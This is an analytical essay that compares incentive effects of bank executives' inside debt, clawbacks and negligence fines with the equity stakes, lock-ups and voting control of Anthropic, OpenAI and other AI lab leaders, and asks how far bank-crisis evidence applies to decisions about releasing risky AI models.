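Debt-like pay, which researchers call inside debt, consists of pensions and deferred pay that the bank owes an executive and may not pay if it fails. Jensen and Meckling suggested in 1976 that executives would gain nothing by shifting risk to lenders if their own mix of debt and shares matched the firm's. In 2010, Bebchuk and Spamann proposed paying bankers partly in bonds and preferred stock. Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro proposed tying pay to the bank's credit default swap spread, the price of insuring against its default. Their scheme could cut an executive's pay as soon as investors became worried, before the bank failed, but it would depend on investors noticing the risk and not expecting a rescue.

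In the earlier example, a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95, and a coin toss leaves the assets at 110 or 85. Suppose 85 of the debts are deposits and the other 10 are junior debt, which ranks behind them, so the junior lenders get nothing if the assets fall to 85. Two executives each have a $10 million stake in the bank. One holds only shares, while the other holds $4 million in shares and $6 million in claims that rank equally with the junior debt.

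| Value of holdings, in millions of dollars | Refuse | Toss succeeds | Toss fails | Average if the bank gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only shares | 10 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Shares and debt | 10 | 18 | 0 | 9 |

If both executives care only about the average, the shareholder accepts the toss and the part-creditor refuses it.

The result depends on the executive's rank among the bank's creditors. If all the bank's debts ranked equally instead, lenders would recover 85 of the 95 they were owed after a failure, and the executive would get back $5.4 million of the $6 million. The average would rise to $11.7 million, and the executive would accept the gamble. The executive would then refuse only if the bank owed them more than $9.50 for every dollar they held in shares. A government rescue that paid every creditor in full would also make the gamble attractive again.

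An executive whose claim ranks behind those of the bank's other creditors has no financial reason to care how bad a failure is, because the claim is worthless whether the bank has assets of 85 or 40 left. An executive who ranks equally with depositors recovers more when the bank has more assets left.

Debt-like pay is less effective against the other gamble from earlier sections, which has a 98% chance of raising the assets to 101 and a 2% chance of cutting them to 40. The part-creditor would still take this gamble. Even if the debt ranked behind deposits, an executive would need to hold almost $9 of it for every dollar in shares to turn the gamble down.

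Bank chief executives had far less. In van Bekkum's (2016) *Inside Debt and Bank Risk*, the median chief executive had 12 cents of debt-like pay for every dollar of shares and options at the end of 2006. That could still affect someone who dislikes risk. An executive with logarithmic utility who holds only shares needs outside wealth equal to the value of the shares to accept the coin toss. Adding 12 cents of low-ranking debt to each dollar of shares raises the outside wealth needed to 1.4 times the value of the shares.

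### Debt-like pay in the crisis

Until 2006, American companies disclosed too little about pensions and deferred pay for researchers to measure them well. New disclosure rules that year allowed researchers to test whether banks whose chief executives held more debt-like pay did better in the crisis.

Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2010), in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis*, studied 371 American banks and bank holding companies, most of them much smaller than the firms in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample. Almost three quarters of the chief executives had some debt-like pay. The main measure of risk was an estimate by Moody's, the credit-rating firm, of each bank's chance of defaulting within a year. The average rose from 0.13% at the end of 2006 to 3.21% at the end of 2008. Banks with a ratio of debt-like pay to shares and options one standard deviation higher had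 2008 estimates about one percentage point lower. They were also less likely to be among the 36 banks that failed by 2011. The dollar and volatility incentives predicted risk and performance on their own, but not once the regressions included debt-like pay.

Van Bekkum found much the same at 319 banks, using a different measure. He divided each executive's ratio of debt-like pay to shares and options by the bank's own ratio of debt to equity. For chief executives, his estimates imply:

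| Outcome | Sample average | Difference where the measure was one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in share value, July 2007 to March 2009 | 53% | 8 percentage points smaller |
| Average loss on the worst 5% of trading days | 11.1% | 0.6 points smaller |
| Write-downs in 2007 and 2008, as a share of assets | 3.3% | 0.8 points smaller |

The results for finance chiefs were similar. Banks with little debt-like pay had also gained more before the crisis, as one would expect if they had taken more risk.

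The differences look large partly because executives varied so much. A one-standard-deviation increase means about nine times as much debt-like pay relative to shares. Doubling that ratio was associated with a fall in share value only 2.5 points smaller. In the main test, debt-like pay was also not significantly related to how badly a bank suffered when other financial firms were in trouble, which is the kind of risk that most concerns the public.

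Bennett and colleagues say their main results could mean either that debt-like pay made executives careful or that careful executives and banks chose it. In 2006, bank supervisors had already given banks with more debt-like pay better ratings for capital, management and earnings. To isolate the effect of pay, the researchers used differences in debt-like pay predicted by the chief executive's age and the state's income tax rate, and still found a link with lower risk. This method works only if age affects risk through pay alone, but elsewhere in the study they control for age because it may reflect an executive's dislike of risk.

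The small amounts of debt-like pay are another reason to suspect that careful people chose it. The average chief executive in the sample had 37 cents of debt-like pay per dollar of shares and options, while the average bank had $5.34 of debt per dollar of equity. On Jensen and Meckling's reasoning, these executives still had much to gain from shifting risk to lenders. Their debt-like pay may have made them somewhat more cautious, but it seems too small to explain most of the difference between banks.

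Executives may also be able to weaken the incentive when it matters most. *Abandon ship*, a study of American public companies in general, models managers who choose how to invest their debt-like pay. It reports evidence that some managers tie this pay less closely to their company's stock in bad times and then take more risk.

### Clawbacks and the unfinished American rule

Two American clawback laws apply to listed companies, but only when their accounts were wrong, so neither applies to a bank that makes a reckless bet and reports it accurately. Logue and colleagues explain that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recover up to a year of pay from a chief executive or finance chief if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. A newer SEC rule requires listed companies to adopt a policy of recovering excess pay from current and former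 executives. It covers three years and applies even if nobody was at fault.

Companies can write broader clawbacks into their own contracts. Logue and colleagues cite studies that associate such clauses with lower risk, but the companies that adopted them may have been more careful anyway. They also note that companies rarely use the clauses they have.

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required six agencies to jointly prohibit incentive pay that encourages "inappropriate risks" at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets, with a deadline of April 2011. The agencies proposed a rule that month and revised the proposal in 2016, according to the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016).

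Bhagat describes the 2016 version, which was strictest for the largest banks. These banks would have had to defer at least 60% of incentive pay for at least four years, and could have cancelled the deferred part if inappropriate risks led to poor results. For seven years after an executive received the pay, the bank could have reclaimed it for fraud, misconduct that seriously harmed the bank, or deliberate misrepresentation.

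Bhagat supported the aim but expected executives to fight in court over what counted as inappropriate. He also objected that the rule left out proceeds from selling stock, which at big banks were usually at least twice salary and bonus. For example, deferring 60% of Fuld's average cash bonus for four years would have kept about $16 million at risk, less than 2% of his stake in Lehman at the end of 2006.

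In May 2024, four of the agencies proposed the rule again. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them, and that the chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) said the proposal could not advance without those two. The SEC moved the proposal to its long-term agenda in 2025, according to The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025). In March 2026, the Federal Reserve told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it had no progress to report. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025) attributes the delay to disagreement over whether to set broad principles or specific requirements.

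The European Union went further and, since 2014, has limited bonuses for bankers whose decisions affect a bank's risk to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agree. Banks must also defer at least 40% of a large bonus for four or five years, and pay at least half of it in shares or similar instruments. The United Kingdom abolished its version of the cap in October 2023. British banks must still be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years, but in 2025 regulators cut the minimum deferral period for the most senior bankers to four years.

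A cap reduces what an executive can gain from a good year. But a bank can respond by raising salaries, which executives keep after a bad year. The cap also does not limit gains on shares they already own.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank tripled its assets in a few years by serving technology companies. It put much of their money into long-term, fixed-rate securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its depositors had more in the bank than the government insured, and in March 2023 they rushed to withdraw their money. Regulators closed the bank on March 10. Signature Bank failed two days later, and First Republic followed in May. GAO reports estimated losses of $22.4 billion from the first two failures and $16.3 billion from the third.

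Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, received about $9.9 million in 2022 and sold shares a few weeks before the bank collapsed, according to Fortune (2023). *Failing bank CEOs got millions* (The Bradford Era, 2025) reported that his salary was less than $1.2 million and that most of the rest was stock awarded for performance.

From January 2021 to March 2023, top executives at the three banks received about $130 million in stock and disposed of about $214 million. They therefore reduced their holdings, as many executives had before 2008, although disposals can include shares withheld for tax. Executives at two of the banks disposed of more than $17 million in the first quarter of 2023, about as much as a year earlier, so there is little sign of a rush to sell at the end of the period. GAO also found that one bank paid bonuses on the day it failed.

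The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank blamed both the bank's managers and how they were paid. Michael Barr, the Fed's head of supervision, wrote that senior managers had responded to the incentives the board gave them and "were not compensated to manage the bank's risk," as Bank Director reports. He suggested tougher minimum standards for incentive pay, but when the other agencies proposed some a year later, the Fed did not join them.

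But pay alone does not explain why these banks failed. Incentive pay made up a median of 86% of executives' compensation at the three failed banks and 83% at eight similar banks. All the packages in GAO's comparison included features meant to discourage excessive risk, in line with federal guidelines. Silicon Valley Bank differed more clearly from other banks in what its managers did. Logue and colleagues describe its combination of uninsured deposits, fixed-interest securities and weak control of interest-rate risk as highly unusual. They say negligence should include conduct seen at the bank, such as removing protection against higher interest rates while rates were rising and repeatedly ignoring internal warnings.

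### A fine for negligence

Logue and colleagues propose fining bank executives whose negligence makes a collapse substantially more likely. The base fine would be five years' total pay, or about $50 million at Becker's 2022 rate, and could triple for gross negligence or crime. It would apply at unlisted banks and to executives who had already left, and insurance could not cover it. A case would begin when a bank failed or needed emergency government help because of its own problems. The regulator would not have to prove that the executive's decision caused the failure.

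The FDIC can already sue executives of failed banks for gross negligence. Logue and colleagues argue that this standard covers only extreme conduct and that the agency has not used its power in a way that deters others.

Fining executives after every failure would be simpler to enforce, but they could not pay for losses in the billions. Suppose protecting a bank against higher interest rates would cut its chance of failure from 4% to 2% but cost the executive $1.5 million in bonuses. If the fine for failure were $50 million, the protection would lower the executive's expected fine by only $1 million, so the executive would still be better off financially, on average, leaving the bank unprotected.

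| Executive's average cost, fine and lost bonuses together | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Fine after any failure | $2.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Fine only for negligence | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |

Under the first rule, the executive does better by leaving the bank unprotected. Under the second, an executive who takes proper care faces no fine, so a fine far smaller than the damage can be enough to make care worthwhile.

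Unlike the changes to pay, a negligence rule can also penalize executives for failing to investigate risks. In the earlier example of the untested loans, the executive was $400,000 better off without a test and faced a 4.8% chance of collapse. If skipping the test counted as negligence, a fine of more than about $8.3 million after a collapse would make the test worthwhile for the executive. The rule would not help executives who investigated carefully but misjudged what they found.

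The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen worries that executives who can be punished for negligence will become too cautious, and that courts will judge them with hindsight. She would punish executives only for acting in bad faith. Logue and colleagues reply that the failures they have in mind clearly break basic rules of banking. They would have courts compare an executive's conduct with accepted practice at similar banks.

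That comparison would work better for Silicon Valley Bank, which stood out, than for the banks of 2006. When many large banks are making the same mistake, an executive who follows them may look reasonable, so the fine would do little to offset the pressure Prince described at Citigroup. The fine could also backfire late in a crisis. Logue and colleagues acknowledge that an executive who expects the bank to fail may have little to lose from a gamble that might save it.

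## What leaders and staff of frontier AI labs own

Fahlenbrach and Stulz could measure the shareholdings of nearly a hundred bank chief executives because listed American companies must disclose what their top executives own. Frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable AI systems, disclosed much less until 2026 because several of the leading ones were private. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, went public in June of that year, after absorbing the AI developer xAI in February. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in November. Anthropic's filings are detailed enough to repeat the main calculations from the bank studies.

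### The founders of Anthropic

Anthropic recognizes seven co-founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each had between 232 million and 244 million shares on September 30, 2026. He took the numbers from the prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Each count includes 2,185,400 options and 639,500 restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that founders receive if they stay long enough. Plain shares made up almost 99% of each stake.

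Lichtenberg estimates that each founder owned about 1.4% of Anthropic. His estimate uses 16.9 billion shares, including those that would be issued if staff exercised their options and Amazon converted its loans to Anthropic into stock. After the offering, 13.4 billion shares existed, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). By that count, each founder owned almost 1.8%.

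Anthropic's seven co-founders hold almost equal stakes, which is rare and reflects a deliberate policy. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company also pays all seven the same. Benjamin Mann has worked there since the beginning and is often called a co-founder, but Anthropic does not count him as one, and his stake is not public.

Each founder sold only 1.4% of his or her shares in the offering. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each sold 3,378,378 shares. Seven times that number is 23,648,646, exactly the total that Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 for sales by existing shareholders. At $83 a share, each founder received about $280 million before tax and fees. Dario Amodei kept about 237 million shares.

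### One founder's dollar incentive

A founder's dollar incentive changes with the share price. Anthropic's stock fell as low as $73.85 in its second week of trading and closed at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The table shows the dollar incentive from Amodei's 237.3 million shares at three prices and compares it with the $468,000 that the median bank chief stood to gain at the end of 2006.

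| Price | Value of the stake | Gain if the share price rises 1% | Multiple of the bank median |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offering price, November 18, 2026) | $19.7 billion | $197 million | 420 |
| $81.91 (close, November 24, 2026) | $19.4 billion | $194 million | 415 |
| $106.45 (close, November 30, 2026) | $25.3 billion | $253 million | 540 |

The last figure is still more than 300 times the bank median after adjusting for inflation, which raised American consumer prices by roughly two thirds between 2006 and 2026. The table counts Amodei's options as shares, which makes little difference because they are less than 1% of the total. At the November 30 price, his stake was worth about 24 times James Cayne's stake in Bear Stearns, the largest in the bank study.

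The gap is much smaller on the other measure that Fahlenbrach and Stulz used, which is how much a chief executive gains for every $1,000 that shareholders gain. Amodei gains about $17.70, compared with $10 for the median bank chief. His percentage stake is less than twice as large as a typical bank chief's, and his dollar incentive is hundreds of times larger mainly because Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion on November 30, far more than any bank in the study.

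The founders' stakes also contain less of the option-like exposure that critics of bankers' pay worried about. The ownership table omits the exercise prices and expiry dates of their options, but the formula from the bank study gives an upper limit. If the options had ten years left and the exercise price that makes them most sensitive to volatility, a rise of one percentage point in volatility would add about $2.9 million to the value of a founder's 2.2 million options, or little more than 1% of the dollar incentive. Among the bank chiefs, the median volatility incentive was about 11% of the median dollar incentive.

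A founder's yearly pay is also small compared with their stake. Gerut reports that in 2026 Anthropic granted each of the Amodeis about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted stock units, and raised their salaries to $1.4 million. Even if each option were worth as much as a share, this package would be worth about $460 million at the November 30 price. The founder's stake is more than fifty times that, while the median bank CEO's stake was eight times a year's pay.

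### When founders and staff can sell

Before the offering, insiders agreed to a lock-up, which requires them to wait before selling most of their shares. Novaknown reports that the founders may sell 29% of their shares about 180 days after trading began, or around mid-May 2027. For Amodei, that is about 69 million shares, worth $7.3 billion at the November 30 price. If he sold them all at that price, his total proceeds from share sales would equal about 42% of the value of his remaining stake. Counting bonuses as well as share sales, the same ratio was under 30% for Cayne at the end of 2006 and roughly 50% for Richard Fuld at Lehman.

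Anthropic let insiders other than its founders sell sooner. These directors, officers, employees and consultants could sell a tenth of their locked-up shares, or up to 315 million in total, as soon as trading began. MarketWatch says there is no immediate way to know how many of them did, and Novaknown notes that employees and consultants do not report their trades. Employees can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026.

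Senior officers do have to report their trades. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, filed a *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026) covering November 27. That day he exercised 830,000 options at $1.299 each and sold the shares for between $90 and $92, making about $74 million before tax. He sold about 5% of the shares and options in the filing. His remaining holdings gave him a dollar incentive of about $15.6 million at the November 30 price, more than thirty times the bank median. Most of those holdings were the same options, which behave almost exactly like shares because their exercise price is so low.

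Anthropic's staff together own more of the company than its founders do. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) cites reports that about 5,300 employees had $232 billion of equity between them when trading began. The lock-up terms suggest this is about right. If 315 million shares are a tenth of what these insiders, including former staff, had locked up, they had 3.15 billion locked-up shares in total, worth $261 billion at the offering price.

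Divided equally, $232 billion would be about $44 million per employee, with a dollar incentive of $438,000. The average Anthropic employee therefore stood to gain or lose almost as much from a 1% change in the share price as the median bank chief executive did in 2006, before allowing for inflation. Early employees probably own far more than recent ones, so the typical employee's stake is likely to be smaller than the average. Large stakes among staff are still a difference from the banks, where researchers looked for them mainly among the top five executives.

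### The pledge and the founders' special share

All seven founders have promised to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropic causes. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable, and doesn't specify when the founders will give or to whom. Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that pay out to charities on a donor's advice. He no longer owns those shares, and the figures above exclude them, but he still votes them.

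Ordinarily, a founder who gives away shares also gives up votes. Anthropic separated the two by creating several kinds of stock, which it describes in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

| Stock | Who has it | Votes | Claim on Anthropic's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, founders, staff and investors | One per share | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
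| Class F, one share | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The single Class F share decides almost everything that goes to a general vote of shareholders, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has one vote on how to cast it. If most of them cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears once the company that owns it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

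A founder keeps a place in that company by keeping 2% of the Class A shares he or she had at the time of the offering. Someone could therefore part with 98% of a stake and have as much say over the special share as before:

| Amodei's position, at the November 30 price | Value of the stake | Gain if the share price rises 1% | Votes on the Class F share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $25.3 billion | $253 million | 1 of 7 |
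| After giving away 80% | $5.1 billion | $51 million | 1 of 7 |
| After parting with 98% | $0.5 billion | $5 million | 1 of 7 |

If all seven founders cut their holdings to the minimum, they would own about a quarter of one percent of Anthropic's shares and still control 50.1% of the general vote. The rule is the same whether they give shares away or sell them, so a founder could also keep this control after selling almost the whole stake. The median bank chief executive in 2006 was in nearly the opposite position, with a great deal of money invested in the bank but only about 1% of its shares.

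Even the smallest stake in the table is large by the standards of the bank study. A founder who had parted with 98% of the shares would still gain about eleven times as much from a 1% rise as the median bank chief did. But people who own $500 million of a company's shares and have already received billions from it are exposed to its failure very differently from people who still have almost all their wealth in it.

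The founders' control also has limits. The trust elects most of the directors, and Anthropic intends its trustees to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. Employees would do so through their Class E votes, and most of them also own shares.

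### OpenAI

Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company. OpenAI has said that he had a small indirect interest through a fund of Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran. OpenAI's board discussed giving him shares in 2024, but he received none when the company reorganized in October 2025. The reorganization turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit with a stated public purpose and is controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

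By the bank studies' measure, Altman's dollar incentive was therefore close to zero at that date. The measure leaves out any shares he expected to receive later, the status and influence that come with running a successful lab, and what he might gain through other companies. For example, Reddit agreed in May 2024 to supply data to OpenAI when Altman was one of Reddit's large shareholders.

OpenAI's staff own shares and have been able to sell some before any stock market listing. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI had authorized more than $10 billion of sales, so they kept many shares they could have sold. In August 2026, employees sold about $7 billion more. These totals don't show what fraction of their holdings the sellers kept, so they aren't enough to compare the sellers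 with the executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman.

### SpaceX, Google and Meta

Elon Musk's exposure is larger than that of any Anthropic founder. In December 2025, the press estimated that he owned about 42% of SpaceX, which a private share sale that month valued at $800 billion. A 1% rise in SpaceX's value would have added about $3.4 billion to his stake. These figures predate the merger with xAI and the June 2026 offering, so they are only a rough guide to what he owns now. The value of his stake also depends on SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, not just on AI.

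In the months before the offering, SpaceX also gave Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. Gerut reports that Musk earns them only if SpaceX reaches set market values and also establishes a human colony on Mars, for one award, or data centers in space, for the other. Together the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion. They work more like options than ordinary shares, because they pay Musk a fortune if SpaceX reaches the targets and nothing if it falls just short. Counting them as ordinary shares would miss most of that incentive.

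Google pays DeepMind staff partly in restricted stock of its parent company, Alphabet, and Meta pays its AI researchers partly in its own restricted stock. The value of both companies still depends heavily on advertising, so an AI accident or breakthrough would usually change the value of these employees' shares by a smaller percentage than it would at a specialist lab. Alphabet's shareholders, including DeepMind staff, also own part of a competitor through Google's investment in Anthropic. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) valued Google's and Amazon's combined stakes in Anthropic at about $316 billion on November 20.

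Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also controls more of his company than he owns. In 2025 he owned about 13% of Meta's shares but had roughly 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Unlike an Anthropic founder, he would lose most of that control if he sold nearly all of his shares.

### Wealth, loans and hedges outside the filings

The most important missing figure is what these people own apart from their company, which was also missing for the banks. From the offering, each Anthropic founder has at least about $280 million outside the company before tax, or 1.1% of the value of Amodei's remaining stake on November 30. Founders may also have savings from earlier jobs, investments in other startups, or money from private sales before the listing. To match any founder's stake in Anthropic, those other assets would have to be worth about $25 billion, which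 seems very unlikely.

Loans are harder to rule out. A founder with $25 billion of stock can borrow against some of it and spend the money without selling a share. The loan would leave the dollar incentive unchanged, but spending the money would make the founder's net worth more sensitive to the share price. If the lender could claim only the shares, however, it would bear part of the loss in a collapse. How much any of the seven has borrowed in this way is not public.

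Later sales and hedges by some of the seven founders may also be hard to follow. Anthropic counts only two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, as executive officers, and Novaknown reports that eight officers and directors file reports of their trades. The other five founders appeared in the prospectus because they were selling in the offering. After the lock-up ends, they may be able to sell or hedge billions of dollars of stock without the prompt reports that let researchers trace how much Cayne and Fuld had cashed out.

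## How far the bank evidence applies to AI developers

Some people find it reassuring that the chief executives of AI companies would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. One participant in an online debate about these companies compared the executives to a king who has to take the same vaccine as his subjects. The participant argued that if they build unsafe AI, they and everyone they care about will die, and "this seems like a really good incentive for them to not build unsafe AI."

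People once reasoned about bankers with large stakes in much the same way, but an AI executive could lose their life as well as a fortune. These two risks need separate treatment because an AI disaster could ruin a company without physically harming anyone who runs it. If a model shut down hospitals and power grids, for example, thousands of people might die and the developer might go bankrupt, while its founders were unharmed. The founders' stake in such a disaster is financial, so the bank evidence applies fairly directly.

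### Size and reach

The premise that executives have much of their wealth in their own company fits Anthropic's founders better than it probably fit most bank chiefs, since almost all of the founders' known wealth is in Anthropic. Sam Altman, by contrast, has almost no shares in OpenAI to lose. But even a founder who lost a $20 billion stake and kept $280 million would still be very rich, despite having lost almost 99% of a fortune.

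The founders cannot sell many more shares before May 2027, so for now they are about as exposed to a fall in the share price as Cayne was at Bear Stearns. They will be less exposed if they sell heavily, as Fuld did at Lehman. Harm from AI may also take longer to appear than losses on bad mortgages, which usually show up within a few years. If someone steals a model and misuses it much later, the executives who approved the model may already have sold their shares.

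### A release that pays its owners

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed, according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026). Suppose a company of that value is deciding whether to release a new model. If all goes well, the release will add $20 billion to its value. But there is a 1% chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm in total, including the destruction of the company.

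| | Average result, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Harm from a disaster (1% of $10 trillion) | −100 |
| Owners' gain if nothing goes wrong (99% of $20 billion) | +19.8 |
| Owners' loss in a disaster (1% of $1.5 trillion) | −15 |
| Owners' overall result | +4.8 |

The release is profitable for the owners even though the average harm is five times the gain. As in the bank's gamble with a 2% chance of disaster, the owners bear only part of the loss. The bank's shareholders bore 5 of a loss of 60, while the owners here bear $1.5 trillion of a loss of $10 trillion.

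An AI company can be in this position without a bank's leverage. The company in the example could have no debt, and its owners would still escape most of the loss because the possible harm is so much more than the company is worth. The people who bear the rest are also worse placed than a bank's lenders, who can ask for higher interest. Someone who has never used the model has no contract with its developer and no way to charge for the risk.

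The 1% figure is arbitrary, so the next table shows how likely a disaster would have to be before different people refused the release. The founder starts with $20 billion in shares and $280 million in other assets and, as in earlier examples, judges outcomes by proportional changes in wealth.

| Who decides | Refuses if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| Everyone affected, if the harm would be $10 trillion | 0.2% |
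| Everyone affected, if the harm would be $100 trillion | 0.02% |
| Shareholders with most of their wealth elsewhere | 1.3% |
| A founder who has kept all the shares | 0.3% |
| A founder who has given away 80% of them | 0.45% |
| A founder who has sold 29% of them and kept the cash | 0.8% |

At a 1% chance of disaster, diversified shareholders would accept the release and the founder would refuse it in all three cases. This is a good financial argument for leaving control with people who have nearly all their wealth in the company. Selling shares weakens the argument because the proceeds add to the founder's other wealth, but giving shares away hardly weakens it.

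But the founder's limit stays at 0.3% whether the disaster would do $10 trillion of harm or $100 trillion, since the founder loses the same amount either way. The calculation may also exaggerate the founder's fear, because it treats a fall from $20 billion to $280 million as just as bad as a fall from $20 million to $280,000, and few people would agree.

The example leaves out what customers gain from the model. Those gains could be far more than $20 billion and would justify taking more risk, but the owners would still have no financial reason to count most of the harm.

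### Who would pay for the harm

Liability law can correct this mismatch only up to the amount the company can pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined which AI developers could pay a claim of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, many startups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed to raise more money from investors after an accident.

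Those answers are already out of date, because Trout used a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a $20 billion claim would cost shareholders just over 1% of their investment. But even the largest developers are judgment-proof in the worst cases, because none could pay for a $10 trillion disaster.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) put judgment-proofness first among the reasons for requiring developers to buy insurance. In the 2025 article, Trout was surprised to conclude that other problems matter more. One reason is that Trout does not think Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. The two men seem to believe that whoever wins the race to build the most advanced AI will decide humanity's future. This is an intuition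 rather than a finding, but it is a useful reminder that money may not explain everything developers do.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, would still require developers to insure against catastrophes. The premium alone would change little. In the release example, a fair price for $20 billion of cover is $200 million, which leaves the owners $4.6 billion ahead. The insurer would have to reduce the risk by inspecting labs, setting safety conditions and paying for research.

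Nuclear power offers a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants and a jointly owned insurer. Operators must now belong to the inspection body to buy cover from the insurer. Trout considers the arrangement unusually effective. But if a disaster caused $10 trillion in losses, an insurer with $20 billion at risk would have no more financial reason than the shareholders to care about the remaining $9.98 trillion.

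Owners might not even lose the whole company. Trout notes that governments increasingly regard AI developers as vital to the economy and national security, so they might rescue one after a disaster, as they rescued banks. But the public could turn against the industry, as it did against nuclear power, and owners who expected that would have more reason to be careful.

### A disaster that kills its makers

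If an AI system killed everyone, a founder would die whether or not they had sold their shares, and Altman would lose as much as anybody. Limited liability would not protect them, and they could not hedge the loss or pass it on to creditors. The size and reach premises therefore hold for everyone who runs a lab, whereas how well they held in 2008 varied greatly from one banker to another. This large difference is a good reason not to assume that AI developers will behave as bankers did.

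Self-interest alone should make people willing to give up a great deal to avoid extinction from AI. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* calculates how much a society should spend to reduce that risk. Across simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged more than 8% of GDP, even without any concern for future generations. Spending nothing was best in some simulations, essentially those where the risk was low and the available methods did little to reduce it.

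The shape premise is less secure, because the gain may still seem worth the risk. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* describes a hypothetical person deciding whether to deploy the largest model so far, who thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the one that threatens humanity. They value humanity's future highly, but not enough to give up their career over a 1% risk.

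A few people may want to develop AI faster to improve their own chances of survival. *Focusing on longevity research*, an online post, suggests that people who are terrified of death want advanced AI soon because they hope it will cure aging. Suppose an executive has a 1% chance of dying each year from other causes and expects AI to end that danger. A two-year delay then means about a 2% chance of dying before AI can help. If the delay lowered the risk of an AI disaster by only one percentage point, an executive who cared only about staying alive would oppose it.

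Such cases aside, belief and freedom are the premises that can fail here in the way they failed at banks.

### What the leaders of AI labs believe

Unlike the bank chiefs, some heads of AI developers have told the public that their products might destroy civilization, so they are aware of the danger. Trout cites Dario Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on that scale, and Sam Altman's description of the worst case as "lights out for all of us." *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in September 2026 that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models.

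AI executives could still be overconfident, as some bank chiefs seem to have been. An executive can believe that AI is extremely dangerous but that their own lab will handle it well. Trout expects this to be common, partly because startup founders tend to be optimists and partly because those who worry least have an advantage in a race. Suppose five labs estimate the risk of building a system at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, and the true figure is 5%. The lab with the 1% estimate will probably build the system first.

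This problem remains even if every lab has good intentions. If each of five labs has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will go ahead.

There are also hints that AI developers avoid learning about their risks. Trout points to news reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. These cases resemble Lehman's habit of leaving its riskiest assets out of its stress tests, although a company may rush a test to meet a deadline rather than to avoid knowing the result.

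For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

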